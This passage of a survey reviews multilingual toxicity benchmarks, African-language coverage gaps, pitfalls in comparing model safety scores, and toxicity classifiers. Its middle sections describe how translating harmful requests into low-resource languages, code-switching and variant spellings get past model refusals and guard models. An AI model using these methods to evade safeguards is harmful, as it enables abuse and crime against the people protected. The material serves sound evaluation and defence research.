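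Across all base models, which are trained only to predict text, size had almost no correlation with toxicity (0.015). Within Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but share their training data, toxicity in English rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. Among chat models, size had no consistent effect. Tuning mattered more than size. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 had an average toxicity score of 0.078, compared with 0.328 for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was not tuned for chat.

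Results for newer models are reported in different units. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) gives Llama 3.1 a score of 0.551 across languages and Gemma 2 a score of 0.481. Because the units differ, the sevenfold gap between Llama 3.1's score and its predecessor's does not mean that Llama 3.1 is seven times as toxic. According to the paper, the most toxic completions drive its scores, which suggests that they measure the worst of several continuations rather than the average.

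*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on both multilingual sets and measured the share of prompts that succeeded as attacks. In English this was 2.3% on RTP-LX and 4.8% on PolygloToxicityPrompts; in Italian it was 3.5% and 8.4%. Rates were high in low-resource languages, but further training in English alone closed the gap on RTP-LX, where they fell to an average of 1.0%, below the 1.6% in high-resource languages.

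The same model family looks much worse on a tougher test. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) used prompts designed to provoke abuse in Singapore's languages, and Llama 3.1 and Mistral gave toxic responses at least 49.5% of the time in several languages. Tamil and Malay were among the worst, but Llama 3.1 also did badly in Chinese, which has plenty of data.

### IndicSafe and the meaning of disagreement

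*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested newer models, including Grok-3 and Claude Sonnet 4, in 12 South Asian languages. The team wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion and Indian politics, and native speakers translated them. A quarter of the prompts are harmless controls. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. "Unsafe" covers false health advice and dangerous instructions as well as abuse, so the results do not measure toxicity alone.

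On identical prompts, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 1.0% for Grok-3 to 49.5% for Qwen 1.5, a small older model. Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers 2.6% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 20.7%.

A prompt received the same label in all languages only 12.8% of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri take this to mean that safety does not transfer reliably, but the measure is very strict. If each of the 12 answers had an 85% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, independently of the others, all 12 would match for only 14% of prompts. By a less strict measure, consistency across languages ranged from 58% for Mistral to 85% for Grok-3. Some of the disagreement is harmless. A model that politely answers in Hindi and refuses in Odia counts as inconsistent, and the annotation guidelines allow an appropriate refusal to be labelled either "safe" or "refusal".

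### What "supports a language" should mean

Developers use "supports" loosely. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, a moderation service, officially supported every language in RTP-LX in early 2024, but de Wynter and colleagues note that evaluations covered only some of them. Here, a detector "accepts" a language if it returns an answer for text in that language, and "supports" it only if its developers have published results on text written or checked by native speakers and labelled by several of them.

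Onuoha and colleagues argue for judging each language's part of a collection separately, by its size, its origin, how far its raters agreed and whether others can obtain it. Test sets should be judged in a similar way, and also by the scripts, dialects and kinds of abuse they cover, since results on Hindi in its standard script are weak evidence of how a model handles Hindi in Latin letters. PolygloToxicityPrompts covers 17 languages but does not fully meet this standard in any of them, because all its toxicity labels come from the Perspective classifier rather than human raters.

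The table also includes three detection resources. AfriHate and OffensEval are collections of labelled posts, while *PolyGuard* (2025) presents a guard model with its own training and test data.

| Test set or detector | Languages | Origin of the text | Hausa or Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | English | Natural | Neither |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts | 11 European languages (English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Czech, Polish, Russian) and six others (Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean) | Natural, about a sixth machine-translated | Neither |
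| RTP-LX | The same 17, plus Danish, Finnish, Hebrew, Hungarian, Norwegian, Serbian and its close relatives, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Ukrainian | Transcreated, with a culture-specific part | Swahili |
| IndicSafe | Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu | Written in English, translated by people | Neither |
| OffensEval 2020 | Arabic, Danish, English, Greek, Turkish | Natural | Neither |
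| AfriHate | At least a dozen African languages | Natural | Both |
| Perspective API (detector) | The 17 of PolygloToxicityPrompts, plus Hinglish | Partly machine-translated training data | Neither |
| PolyGuard (detector) | 17, including Chinese, Czech, English, French and Hindi | Mostly machine-translated training data | Neither |

RTP-LX reaches its total of 28 by counting Chinese twice, once for each script.

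### The gap in African languages

In a Global Voices article, Chamisa (2026) describes Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker who moderated TikTok videos in Kenya. Many were in languages he did not understand, such as Kikuyu and Dinka. If nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported a video, he usually left it up. TikTok declined to say which African languages its automated tools cover.

Chamisa adds that more than 98% of Africa's languages are essentially invisible to moderation systems. The figure comes from *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025), which studied language models but not moderation. It found support for 42 of the continent's roughly 2,000 languages. The four that Chamisa describes as consistently handled (Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy) are the only ones that all the older multilingual models in the study support.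 The study found no clear list of languages for GPT-4 or Gemini.

Current models can do more than those figures suggest. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) reports strong performance in widely spoken languages such as Swahili and Yoruba and uneven performance elsewhere. This makes the lack of tests more serious, because a model that writes good Yoruba can also write insults in it. None of the four prompt sets in the table includes Yoruba. African languages also receive less research attention. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) found 20 to 70 times fewer publications from 2020 to 2024 on the ten largest African languages than on the ten largest worldwide.

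Existing datasets can contain less than they appear to. Onuoha and colleagues audited the Hausa, Swahili and French data in 21 resources. One Hausa dataset was advertised as having 17,150 labelled tweets, but its creators never released them. Another was described as having 986 prompts but provided 300. A Swahili collection of 101,014 items merges three older collections, which AfriHate also draws on, so testing a detector on both may mean using the same tweets twice. The researchers found no material about self-harm or sexual content that speakers had originally written in Hausa or Swahili.

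The problems are not always worse in languages with less data. In the audit, Swahili has original material on political misinformation, from a project about an election, while French has none. Raters also agreed more in Hausa than in Swahili. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.13 in one Kenyan dataset. The audit has a similar weakness, because only one person rated each part and nobody checked how closely a second rater would agree.

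### "Model A is less toxic than model B"

A claim that model A is less toxic than model B in Hindi depends on five premises: both models received the same prompts, the same scorer rated them, the scorer was equally accurate on both models' Hindi, the threshold was the same, and the researchers sampled the continuations in the same way. Comparisons between published results can fail if any of these premises is false.

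Papers that name the same test set often use different prompts. For PolygloToxicityPrompts, Jain and colleagues ran 5,000 prompts per language from across the toxicity scale. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), which proposes a detoxification method, also reports results on this test set, but used about 1,500 English prompts chosen because they were likely to provoke toxic text. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found low toxicity in most models, but it scored their responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. A model that politely refuses such prompts scores close to zero, even if it would write toxic text when continuing an angry forum post.

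The scorer differs as well. GPT-4o's labels in IndicSafe and Perspective's scores measure different things, and Perspective itself changed over time.

As for the third premise, a uniform bias, like the factor of 0.6 in the earlier example, would leave A and B in the right order. The order can be wrong if the scorer's errors depend on the model, for example because one model insults people in slang that the scorer misses. Models also sometimes answer in the wrong language, so one model's English may be compared with another's Hindi. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* reports scores with and without such answers and calls the differences minimal, but in one case they reverse a ranking. After tuning on Jigsaw comments, Gemma 2 scores 0.511 against Aya Expanse's 0.547 if all answers count, but 0.559 against 0.535 if only answers in the right language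 count.

Whether a measure uses a threshold can also reverse a ranking. In the high-resource languages, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest average toxicity of the six multilingual models that Jain and colleagues compared, but the lowest toxicity probability (26.4% at a threshold of 0.5). Its typical text scored slightly higher than the other models', but fewer of its prompts led to clearly toxic text.

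Sampling settings include the number of continuations per prompt, their length and their randomness. Jain and colleagues drew ten continuations per prompt, while RealToxicityPrompts uses 25. They set the same length limit for every model, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's continuations averaged 524 characters and those of the smallest BLOOMZ model only 96. They suspect that BLOOMZ scored well partly because its continuations were so short. Perspective's limit of 501 characters would have reduced this advantage by leaving the ends of many GPT-3.5-Turbo answers unscored.

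### Remedies and what they cost

Jain and colleagues, too, advise against copying scores from older papers. If the prompts or sampling differed, researchers have to rerun the older models, not just rescore saved texts. This takes computing time and access to those models, which companies often withdraw.

Translating all answers into English before scoring them removes differences in how the scorer treats each language. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) tried this with GPT-4's answers in 18 languages, and the toxicity scores generally fell. Perspective may have overrated the toxicity of the originals, or the translations may have softened the insults, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

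Human labels would settle more, but they are expensive. De Wynter and colleagues paid annotators between $10 and $46.50 an hour, depending partly on the country. Ten continuations for each of RTP-LX's roughly 1,100 prompts would make about 11,000 texts. If three people each label all of them at 100 texts an hour, the cost is roughly $3,300 to $15,300 for one model in one language. Reading thousands of abusive texts also harms annotators. Onuoha and colleagues found a dataset that doesn't report agreement between raters because measuring it would have exposed more people to the material.

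They also ask creators of datasets to publish a table with the size, origin and rater agreement for each language. This takes almost no work if the creators already have the figures, but it can make a dataset look less impressive. Dan and colleagues call for shared evaluation protocols and for labels from several cultures, two aims that partly conflict. For example, Thai prompts about the monarchy allow a fair comparison of two models in Thai, but they have no real equivalent in Finnish, so the results can't show whether either model is more toxic in Thai than in Finnish.

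## How choosing or mixing languages weakens safeguards

A request for help with a burglary means much the same in most languages, unlike a question about the Thai monarchy. Researchers who test safeguards therefore usually translate one set of harmful requests into many languages and compare how often models respond unsafely in each. These sets mix requests for abusive text with requests about weapons, theft and fraud, so they are only partly about toxicity.

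### Who acts and what varies

A safeguard can fail in another language without anyone attacking it. Deng and colleagues (2024), who built the test set MultiJail, distinguish unintentional from intentional jailbreaks. In the unintentional kind, as Dan and colleagues summarise it, an ordinary user writes in an underrepresented language. In the intentional kind, an adversary combines a request in another language with explicit malicious instructions. An adversary can also rely on the language alone.

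| Situation | Who acts | What differs from a plain English request |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly covered language | An ordinary user writing as usual | The language of the whole message |
| Chosen language | An adversary, who may not speak the language | The language of the whole message |
| Translation in between | An adversary, or a product that translates automatically | The language, and any meaning that translation loses or adds |
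| Mixed languages | A bilingual user or an adversary | The language changes between messages or within one |
| Mixed or non-standard script | A user with a Latin keyboard, or an adversary | The letters and the spelling |

Different unsafe-response rates matter to users and adversaries, even when they send the same text. A Swahili speaker depends on the rate in Swahili, while an adversary can try many languages and needs only one to work. Suppose a model's rate is 2% in nine languages and 30% in a tenth. The average, 4.8%, is too high for speakers of the nine languages and far too low for speakers of the tenth or an adversary who finds it.

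Fine-tuning can also weaken a finished model's safeguards, but it changes the model itself, while everything in the table changes only the text the model receives.

### The belief that fewer resources mean weaker safety

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into low-resource languages and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 1% in English. The rates were much lower in languages with more data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts this result alongside one from MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in English and nine other languages. In the MultiJail result, low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to elicit harmful content. MultiJail became the usual source for the belief that models are less safe in languages with fewer resources.

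The threefold figure applies even when users have no adversarial intent, but it measures responses to requests chosen because they were harmful. It doesn't show how often people who chat in Bengali receive a harmful answer.

*The Language Barrier* (2024) found that models gave more harmful answers in low-resource languages, and also more answers that had nothing to do with the request. The paper suggests that models had too little data in these languages in both pretraining and safety training. In a count of unsafe answers, the irrelevant answers partly offset the increase in harmful ones, because an irrelevant answer doesn't help a criminal.

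The pattern already had exceptions in 2024, when *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* tested five models in the EU's 24 official languages. Mistral Large 2 accepted more harmful requests in languages with fewer resources, but for Llama 3.1 405B the relationship was not significant. Of the 19 harmful requests accepted in Latvian, two had become harmless in translation.

### Models that are least safe in English

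*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of the belief. The researchers gave the MultiJail requests to 16 models from five companies, mostly small or fast versions such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran the models at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten answers from each to every request in every language. GPT-5.2 judged the resulting 1.9 million answers.

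Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. The share is similar when each model is counted once (6 of 16), so repeated configurations don't explain the result. The 22 include all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude ones, so the result depends heavily on Grok. Grok's unsafe-response rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's rate was only about 3% across all languages, so its differences between languages were small. GPT models often followed the older pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

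To separate the possible reasons for an unsafe answer, Zhang and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing that distinguishes a hard exam question from a weak pupil. Here the models are the pupils and the requests are the questions. The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. An x of 0 gives 0.5, and larger values approach 1.

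| Term | Describes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | A model | How safely it responds in general |
| δ | A model in one language | How much safer it is there than in English, or less safe if negative |
| β | A request | How hard it is to handle safely in English |
| γ | A language | Extra difficulty shared by all requests in that language |
| τ | A request in one language | Extra difficulty that only this request has in that language |
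| α | A request | How sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so a model with θ = 1.5 answers a request with α = 1 and β = 0 safely with probability σ(1.5), or 0.82. If the request is translated into a language with γ = 0.3, where it also has τ = 0.7, the probability falls to σ(1.5 − 1.0) = σ(0.5), or 0.62, and the chance of an unsafe answer rises from 18% to 38%. But if the model also has δ = 1.2 in that language, the probability is σ(1.7), or 0.85, and the model is safer than in English. With δ back at zero and α = 2, the probability of a safe answer is 0.95 in English and 0.73 in the other language.

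The formula needs extra assumptions, because if every request is harder in Javanese, either γ or many separate values of τ could explain it. Zhang and colleagues look for 40 "anchor" requests that seem about equally hard in every language, and they assume that most values of τ are close to zero. The choice of anchors is the method's weak point. When they simulated half the requests being harder in the other languages and none being easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable, which is worse than choosing at random. The figure was 27% in a simulation with a mixture closer to their own estimates. The reversal does not depend on the choice of anchors, since a plain count of unsafe answers shows it in the same 22 configurations.

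The estimates also partly support the older belief. In Javanese, 44% of requests were harder than in English, as were 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more from one attempt to the next, so a test that collects a single answer per request is least reliable in those languages.

Among the 100 largest values of τ, the average was 4.02 for theft, 2.29 for hate speech and 2.17 for bullying. This suggests that changing the language weakens safeguards against abusive text less than it weakens those against some physical crimes, though the evidence comes only from these extreme cases.

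Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations produced some of the most extreme values. In Bengali, one request about stealing a car became a question about warming it up, and 57% of the answers counted as unsafe. Native speakers rated 945 translated requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable or serious faults in 11% of them. They also examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme values, and in 12 of these the subject was foreign to the culture or the wording sounded less threatening.

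It is still unclear why Grok does worse in English. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it seemed safer in Bengali because it did not understand the requests. Across four languages, they found incomprehension in only 2.2% of its answers, and correcting for it changed the rates by less than one percentage point. Requests written by English speakers may also work best in English. Zhang and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, partly because 22 of 53 configurations showed the same reversal on XSafety, a test set that used machine translation. That result is good evidence against a fault peculiar to MultiJail's translations, but weaker evidence against an effect of English authorship, because XSafety also translates existing tests.

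### A study of 79 languages, and how both results can hold

An October 2026 study of ten models in 79 languages suggests the opposite. When asked in other languages, the models gave unsafe answers to 21.9% to 44.4% of the requests they had handled safely in English. Nine of the ten models change rank depending on how this rate is calculated.

In January, Welo Data, which sells multilingual data to AI developers, described a study of the same size. According to Web Summit Qatar (2026), the study covered 210,000 pairs of models and prompts and found that safety was strongest in English and weakened across models in low-resource languages. Welo Data's *Global Security Blind Spots* states that translation alone often bypassed the safeguards, but its public summary gives no rates, and the company has a commercial interest in the finding.

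The October figures include only requests that were answered safely in English, so the English unsafe rate is zero and no other language can look safer. Suppose a model answers 22 of 100 requests unsafely in English and 12 in Bengali, and four of those 12 were answered safely in English. English is the less safe language, but counting only the 78 requests answered safely in English gives an unsafe rate of 0% for English and 5% for Bengali. This calculation helps a developer who has tested only in English judge how far to trust the result, but it can't show which language is safest. Some of the four requests might also have failed on a second attempt in English, so repeating the English test would show how much of the loss of safety is due to language.

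However, this selection does not explain why the October figures are so high. If a model answers 5 of 100 requests unsafely in each language, it can answer at most 5 of the 95 requests it handled safely in English unsafely in Swahili. Most of the configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested had overall rates below 12%, so rates of 21.9% and more must also come from differences in the models, requests, languages or judging. A list of 79 languages almost certainly includes many with less data than Swahili.

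Results also differ depending on how researchers count garbled and uncomprehending answers. Suppose a model responds to 100 requests in Yoruba with 20 harmful answers, 30 refusals and 50 pieces of nonsense. Its unsafe-response rate is 20% if nonsense counts as safe, but 40% if researchers leave it out. A second model that writes fluent Yoruba and gives 30 harmful answers and 70 refusals has a rate of 30% either way, so the counting method determines which model appears safer.

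In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the share of prompts that drew harmful answers from Aya 101, an older open model, was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. According to the paper, a lower rate is a sign of safety only if the model understood the prompts. GPT-4o Mini gave harmful answers to 18% of prompts in English and 41% in Yoruba, while the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash was nearly the same in both languages.

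### Differences between models

Other results from 2026 also vary more by model than language resources alone would predict. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, although Turkish has more digital text than Bengali. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe requests about equally often in all languages, but it refused 6.4% of the harmless ones in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A single score combining safety and helpfulness would not distinguish Llama's failure to refuse unsafe requests from Qwen's refusal of harmless ones.

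Even for one model, the size of the gap depends on the test. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to none of 75 English prompts and to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. The paper contrasts this with the 79% for GPT-4 in 2023 and calls the lower rate consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. The comparison can't establish that training explains the difference, because the models and prompts also differ. The sample is also too small to rank the five languages, which had five to eight unsafe answers each.

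Translating a request and adapting it to local culture can affect safeguards differently. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 59 languages, found that translated requests got past the safeguards of Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. In a comparison of four models in eight languages, adding local references made requests more successful against the smaller Apertus model in every language, but less successful against the other three models in most languages. A developer who tests only translations could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk from requests that local people would write.

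Larger open models also differ in how much language affects their safety. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), models could use a tool or answer directly. When Gemma-4-31B answered harmful requests directly, 1.7% to 24.5% of its answers were harmful, depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo. Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful direct answers in any of the seven languages, though it gave some harmful answers after using the tool.

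*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) includes stronger models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored the maximum of 1.00 for safety, in English and in the full sample of four languages. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower in the full sample than in English, though three of them scored slightly higher. These figures understate the gap between English and the other languages because a quarter of the full sample is English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, which means it scored about 0.49 in the other three languages. The perfect scores are strong evidence that a gap is avoidable, but they do not show how these models handle Igbo or Javanese.

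An average across models can mislead too. *Lumen-bench* (2026) points out that one very unsafe model can raise a language's average, so it compares each model with itself across languages on identical scenarios. Even then, the evidence for a safety gap depended on the language, the prompt and the checks. In Zhang and colleagues' data, English was the least safe language overall, mainly because of Grok.

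The effect of language may also depend on the length of the conversation. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study by Marx and Dunaiski (2026) in which language significantly affected harmful output over several turns but not in single requests. Most of the rates in this section come from single requests, so they may miss failures that develop as a conversation continues.

### Code-switching, borrowing and dialect

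All these tests use one language at a time, but bilingual people often switch between languages. This code-switching draws on two languages that the speaker keeps separate. It is easy to confuse with borrowing, in which a word becomes part of the language that takes it. French speakers who know no English still say "le week-end", for example. Writing only in a dialect, such as Egyptian Arabic, is not code-switching either. Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English but has its own grammar, so a Pidgin sentence is not English with foreign words mixed in.

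Some words are hard to assign to one language. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), bilingual annotators judged mixed-language sentences written by a model. They found English words such as "crash" and "update" natural in French because French speakers commonly use them unchanged. However, most of the model's French-English sentences were understandable but not what a bilingual speaker would say, such as an English question containing the French words for "year" and "museum".

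The distinction affects what data a safeguard needs. Ordinary French text already contains borrowed words, so a French dataset will cover many of them. Covering a dialect requires text from its speakers, and covering code-switching requires text that mixes the two languages the way bilinguals do. If a program makes a test set by swapping words, the results may show how a model handles odd input from an adversary but give little evidence of how it handles a bilingual user's writing.

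Ordinary users may also switch languages at different points than the tests cover. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) observed 42 students in Aruba and Curaçao, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamento or Papiamentu. In two five-minute chats with a chatbot, the students switched languages between messages but rarely within one. English dominated both chats. The creole and Spanish together made up 15% of messages about university life and 24% of those about local food and culture. The sample is small and comes from one region, but it suggests that safety tests should also switch languages between messages.

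### What happens when languages are mixed

*Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether four guard models could recognise the MultiJail requests in English, in other languages and in a code-switched version. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Guard model | English | Other languages | Code-switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 94.5 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
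| MD-Judge | 92.3 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.3 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 75.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that code-switching causes a significant drop in the guards' performance, which is true compared with English. But only Llama Guard 3 did worse on code-switched text than on text in other languages, and the difference was small. MD-Judge did much better on code-switched text. The familiar English words in it probably helped the guards.

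Every MultiJail request is supposed to be harmful, so a guard's F1 score can be converted into the share of requests it caught. MD-Judge caught roughly 86% in English, 23% in other languages and 33% in mixed text. A guard that flagged everything would catch 100%. Aegis-Defensive wrongly flagged many harmless prompts in low-resource languages on another dataset, so its high MultiJail scores may partly reflect a tendency to over-flag.

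These guards are now old. *Minionese* (2026) has since tested whether models themselves refuse requests written in several kinds of altered text, across 18 languages at four resource levels. The pattern of failures differed for each kind. Code-switched requests still got past refusals in the languages with the fewest resources, while the effect of transliteration depended on the script. Code-switching probably works there because a model may not understand a request written entirely in a very low-resource language but can still follow one that is partly in English. English words can therefore help a guard catch a request and also help a model answer it.

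Papers that develop attacks report even higher success rates for mixed-language requests, but they select for requests that work, so their rates do not apply to ordinary bilingual users.

### Why unusual text gets past safeguards

Text that mixes languages often contains token sequences that were rare in training. Swahili speakers can add Swahili prefixes to an English verb, as in "nimedownload" ("I have downloaded"). Both parts may appear thousands of times in the training data but seldom together. An unfamiliar sequence may produce internal vectors that are a weaker match for the features the model has learned to refuse.

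Training data that mixes languages is also scarce. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) traced the difficulty to pretraining on text in one language at a time, written in its standard script. Transliteration added to the problem because the model had not been trained on text that looked like it. Current models train on far more of the web, including forums where people mix languages, but the datasets made for studying code-switching remain narrow. Bush and colleagues cite a review of 68 such datasets, most of which pair a language with English and so would not cover a mixture of Papiamentu and Spanish.

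Variant spellings make abuse harder to detect. A four-word Hindi insult can be written 81 ways in Latin letters if each word has three common spellings. A training set with a few hundred examples of abuse will miss most of these versions. Converting Hindi words back to their standard script before checking the text would help, but software has to guess which words are Hindi and which are English, and a wrong guess can turn a harmless word into an insult.

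A model may also understand a harmful request and still fail to refuse it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto argue for this explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). In one of their comparisons, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 82.5% in Arabic and 22.9% in Swahili. On their account, the model's internal vectors still mark the Swahili requests as harmful, but this does not trigger a refusal. *PowerBench* cites similar evidence from four open models and four African languages. If this is right, developers could strengthen the link between recognizing harm and refusing without first teaching the model much more Swahili.

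*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) challenges this view. Its hard negatives are harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. When a test includes them, the internal distinction between harmful and harmless text becomes weaker in languages with fewer resources. In Swahili, a model could therefore tell a request about murder from one about cooking, yet confuse it with the question about the frozen program. Strengthening the link between this distinction and refusal would make such a model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

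## Toxicity classifiers and translation into English

When a model fails to refuse a request or insults its user, a separate detector can catch the text. Developers who need a detector for a language without labelled data can use a list of bad words, a classifier trained on other languages, or a translator followed by an English classifier.

### Word lists

A word-list detector flags any text that contains an entry from the list. The largest collection covers 200 languages and comes from Meta's translation project *No Language Left Behind* (2022). Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* that translators produced most of these lists from an English one, so English-centred choices carried over. The detector matches only whole words, so it doesn't find "ass" in "assistant".

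Dutch insults show how word lists can fail. Many of them wish a disease on someone. "Krijg de tering" literally means "get consumption", the old name for tuberculosis, and amounts to "drop dead". A list that contains "tering" will catch this insult, but it will also flag a history book about people who died of the disease. It will miss "teringlijer" ("consumption sufferer"), a common insult, because Dutch writes compounds as one word. Even with that compound added, the list would miss its plural, its misspellings and dozens of similar compounds.

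Costa-jussà and colleagues asked native speakers to check translations that the lists had flagged. In Simplified Chinese, 29 of 49 flagged sentences were harmless in context, and in Persian 36% of 1,192 were. The share was below 1% in Catalan, French, Spanish and Basque. The speakers also read samples of unflagged sentences and found insults that the lists had missed in 2.9% of the French sentences and 2.5% of the Basque ones. They counted only variants of words already on the list, so the true number of misses may be higher. The researchers left out 27 languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Thai, because their software could not reliably separate words in those languages.

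Anyone can see why a word list flagged a text, but trained classifiers find more abuse. In *Seamless* (2023), a speech-translation project, a classifier improved recall (the share of toxic items caught) by almost 30% over word lists at the same precision (the share of flagged items that are toxic).

### How an encoder becomes a classifier

XLM-R, the multilingual encoder that many detectors build on, learned from text in 100 languages by predicting hidden tokens. To turn it into a toxicity classifier, developers add a small final layer called a classification head. The encoder converts a comment into a vector h, and the head computes

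score = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is the function from the previous section that turns any number into a probability. At first the scores are meaningless. During training, the software compares each comment's score with its human label and adjusts w, b and usually the encoder's own weights to reduce the error.

Suppose that after training on English, the classifier's score depends on only one feature of the vector, a, which measures how strongly the vector resembles those of English insults. The score is σ(5a − 2), so an English insult with a = 0.9 scores 0.92. If the encoder gives the insult's Spanish translation a similar vector, with a = 0.8, the translation scores 0.88, even though the classifier was trained without Spanish labels. But if the encoder learned little Hausa in pretraining, the Hausa translation might have a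 = 0.3 and score only 0.38. Researchers call it zero-shot transfer when a classifier is applied to a language that has no labels in its training data.

Researchers usually measure how well a classifier separates toxic from harmless texts by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of toxic texts caught against the share of harmless texts flagged at every threshold. AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two toxic texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the toxic text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a high AUC in Hindi does not mean that a threshold chosen for English will work for Hindi.

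The broadest test of transfer is OmniTOX, a classifier that Meta describes in *Omnilingual MT* (2026). Its encoder maps sentences in 1,600 languages to vectors of 1,024 numbers. Its developers kept the encoder fixed and trained only a small network on top, which took about five minutes. When trained on English and Spanish alone, the network had a mean AUC of 0.82 across 30 languages. Adding labels in the other 28 raised it only to 0.85. Replacing the encoder accounted for 90% of OmniTOX's improvement over its predecessor, *MuTox* (2024), which suggests that good vectors matter more than a sophisticated classifier.

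Scores for the English-and-Spanish version varied widely around the average, from 0.62 in its worst language to 0.97 in its best. Most languages had fewer than 250 test sentences, so some of that range is noise. Nobody has tested OmniTOX on the other 1,570 or so languages, including those with the least training text for the encoder.

### Where transfer breaks down

Classifiers can fail because the encoder produces weak vectors, often as a result of fragmented tokens. When a tokenizer splits an unfamiliar word into five or six pieces, the encoder has to reconstruct the word's meaning from fragments that also occur in unrelated words. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, blame this for their classifier's poor results in Icelandic, which has many word endings.

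Transfer can also fail in languages with plenty of text, because an insult may have no counterpart in the language of the training labels. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022) repeats results by Nozza (2021), who trained hate-speech classifiers in English, Spanish or Italian and tested them in the other two. For hate against women, four of the six transfers lowered the F1 score by more than 25%. Nozza suspected that offensive interjections were the cause. An Italian who misses a train may exclaim "porca puttana", roughly "damn it", although "puttana" means "whore". A classifier trained without Italian labels can mistake this for an attack on a woman.

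Larger encoders may not solve this, because the difference is in how people use the phrase. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) still lists taboo and colloquial expressions among the failures of zero-shot transfer. It cites work on English, Chinese and Korean in which a few labelled examples from the target language partly helped. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) mainly recommends collecting and labelling data in the target language.

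### Reading characters instead of tokens

A character- or byte-level model does not use a fixed token list. It reads text as individual letters, or as the bytes that computers use to store them, and learns which groups of them matter. "Bewakoof" and "bewkuf", two spellings of the Hindi insult mentioned earlier, share most of their letters. Insults that users misspell on purpose also share most of their letters with the usual spelling.

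*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a byte-level model called Charformer that Google put into its scoring service. In the developers' own tests, the model beat strong alternatives on code-switched text, disguised spellings and hate expressed through emoji.

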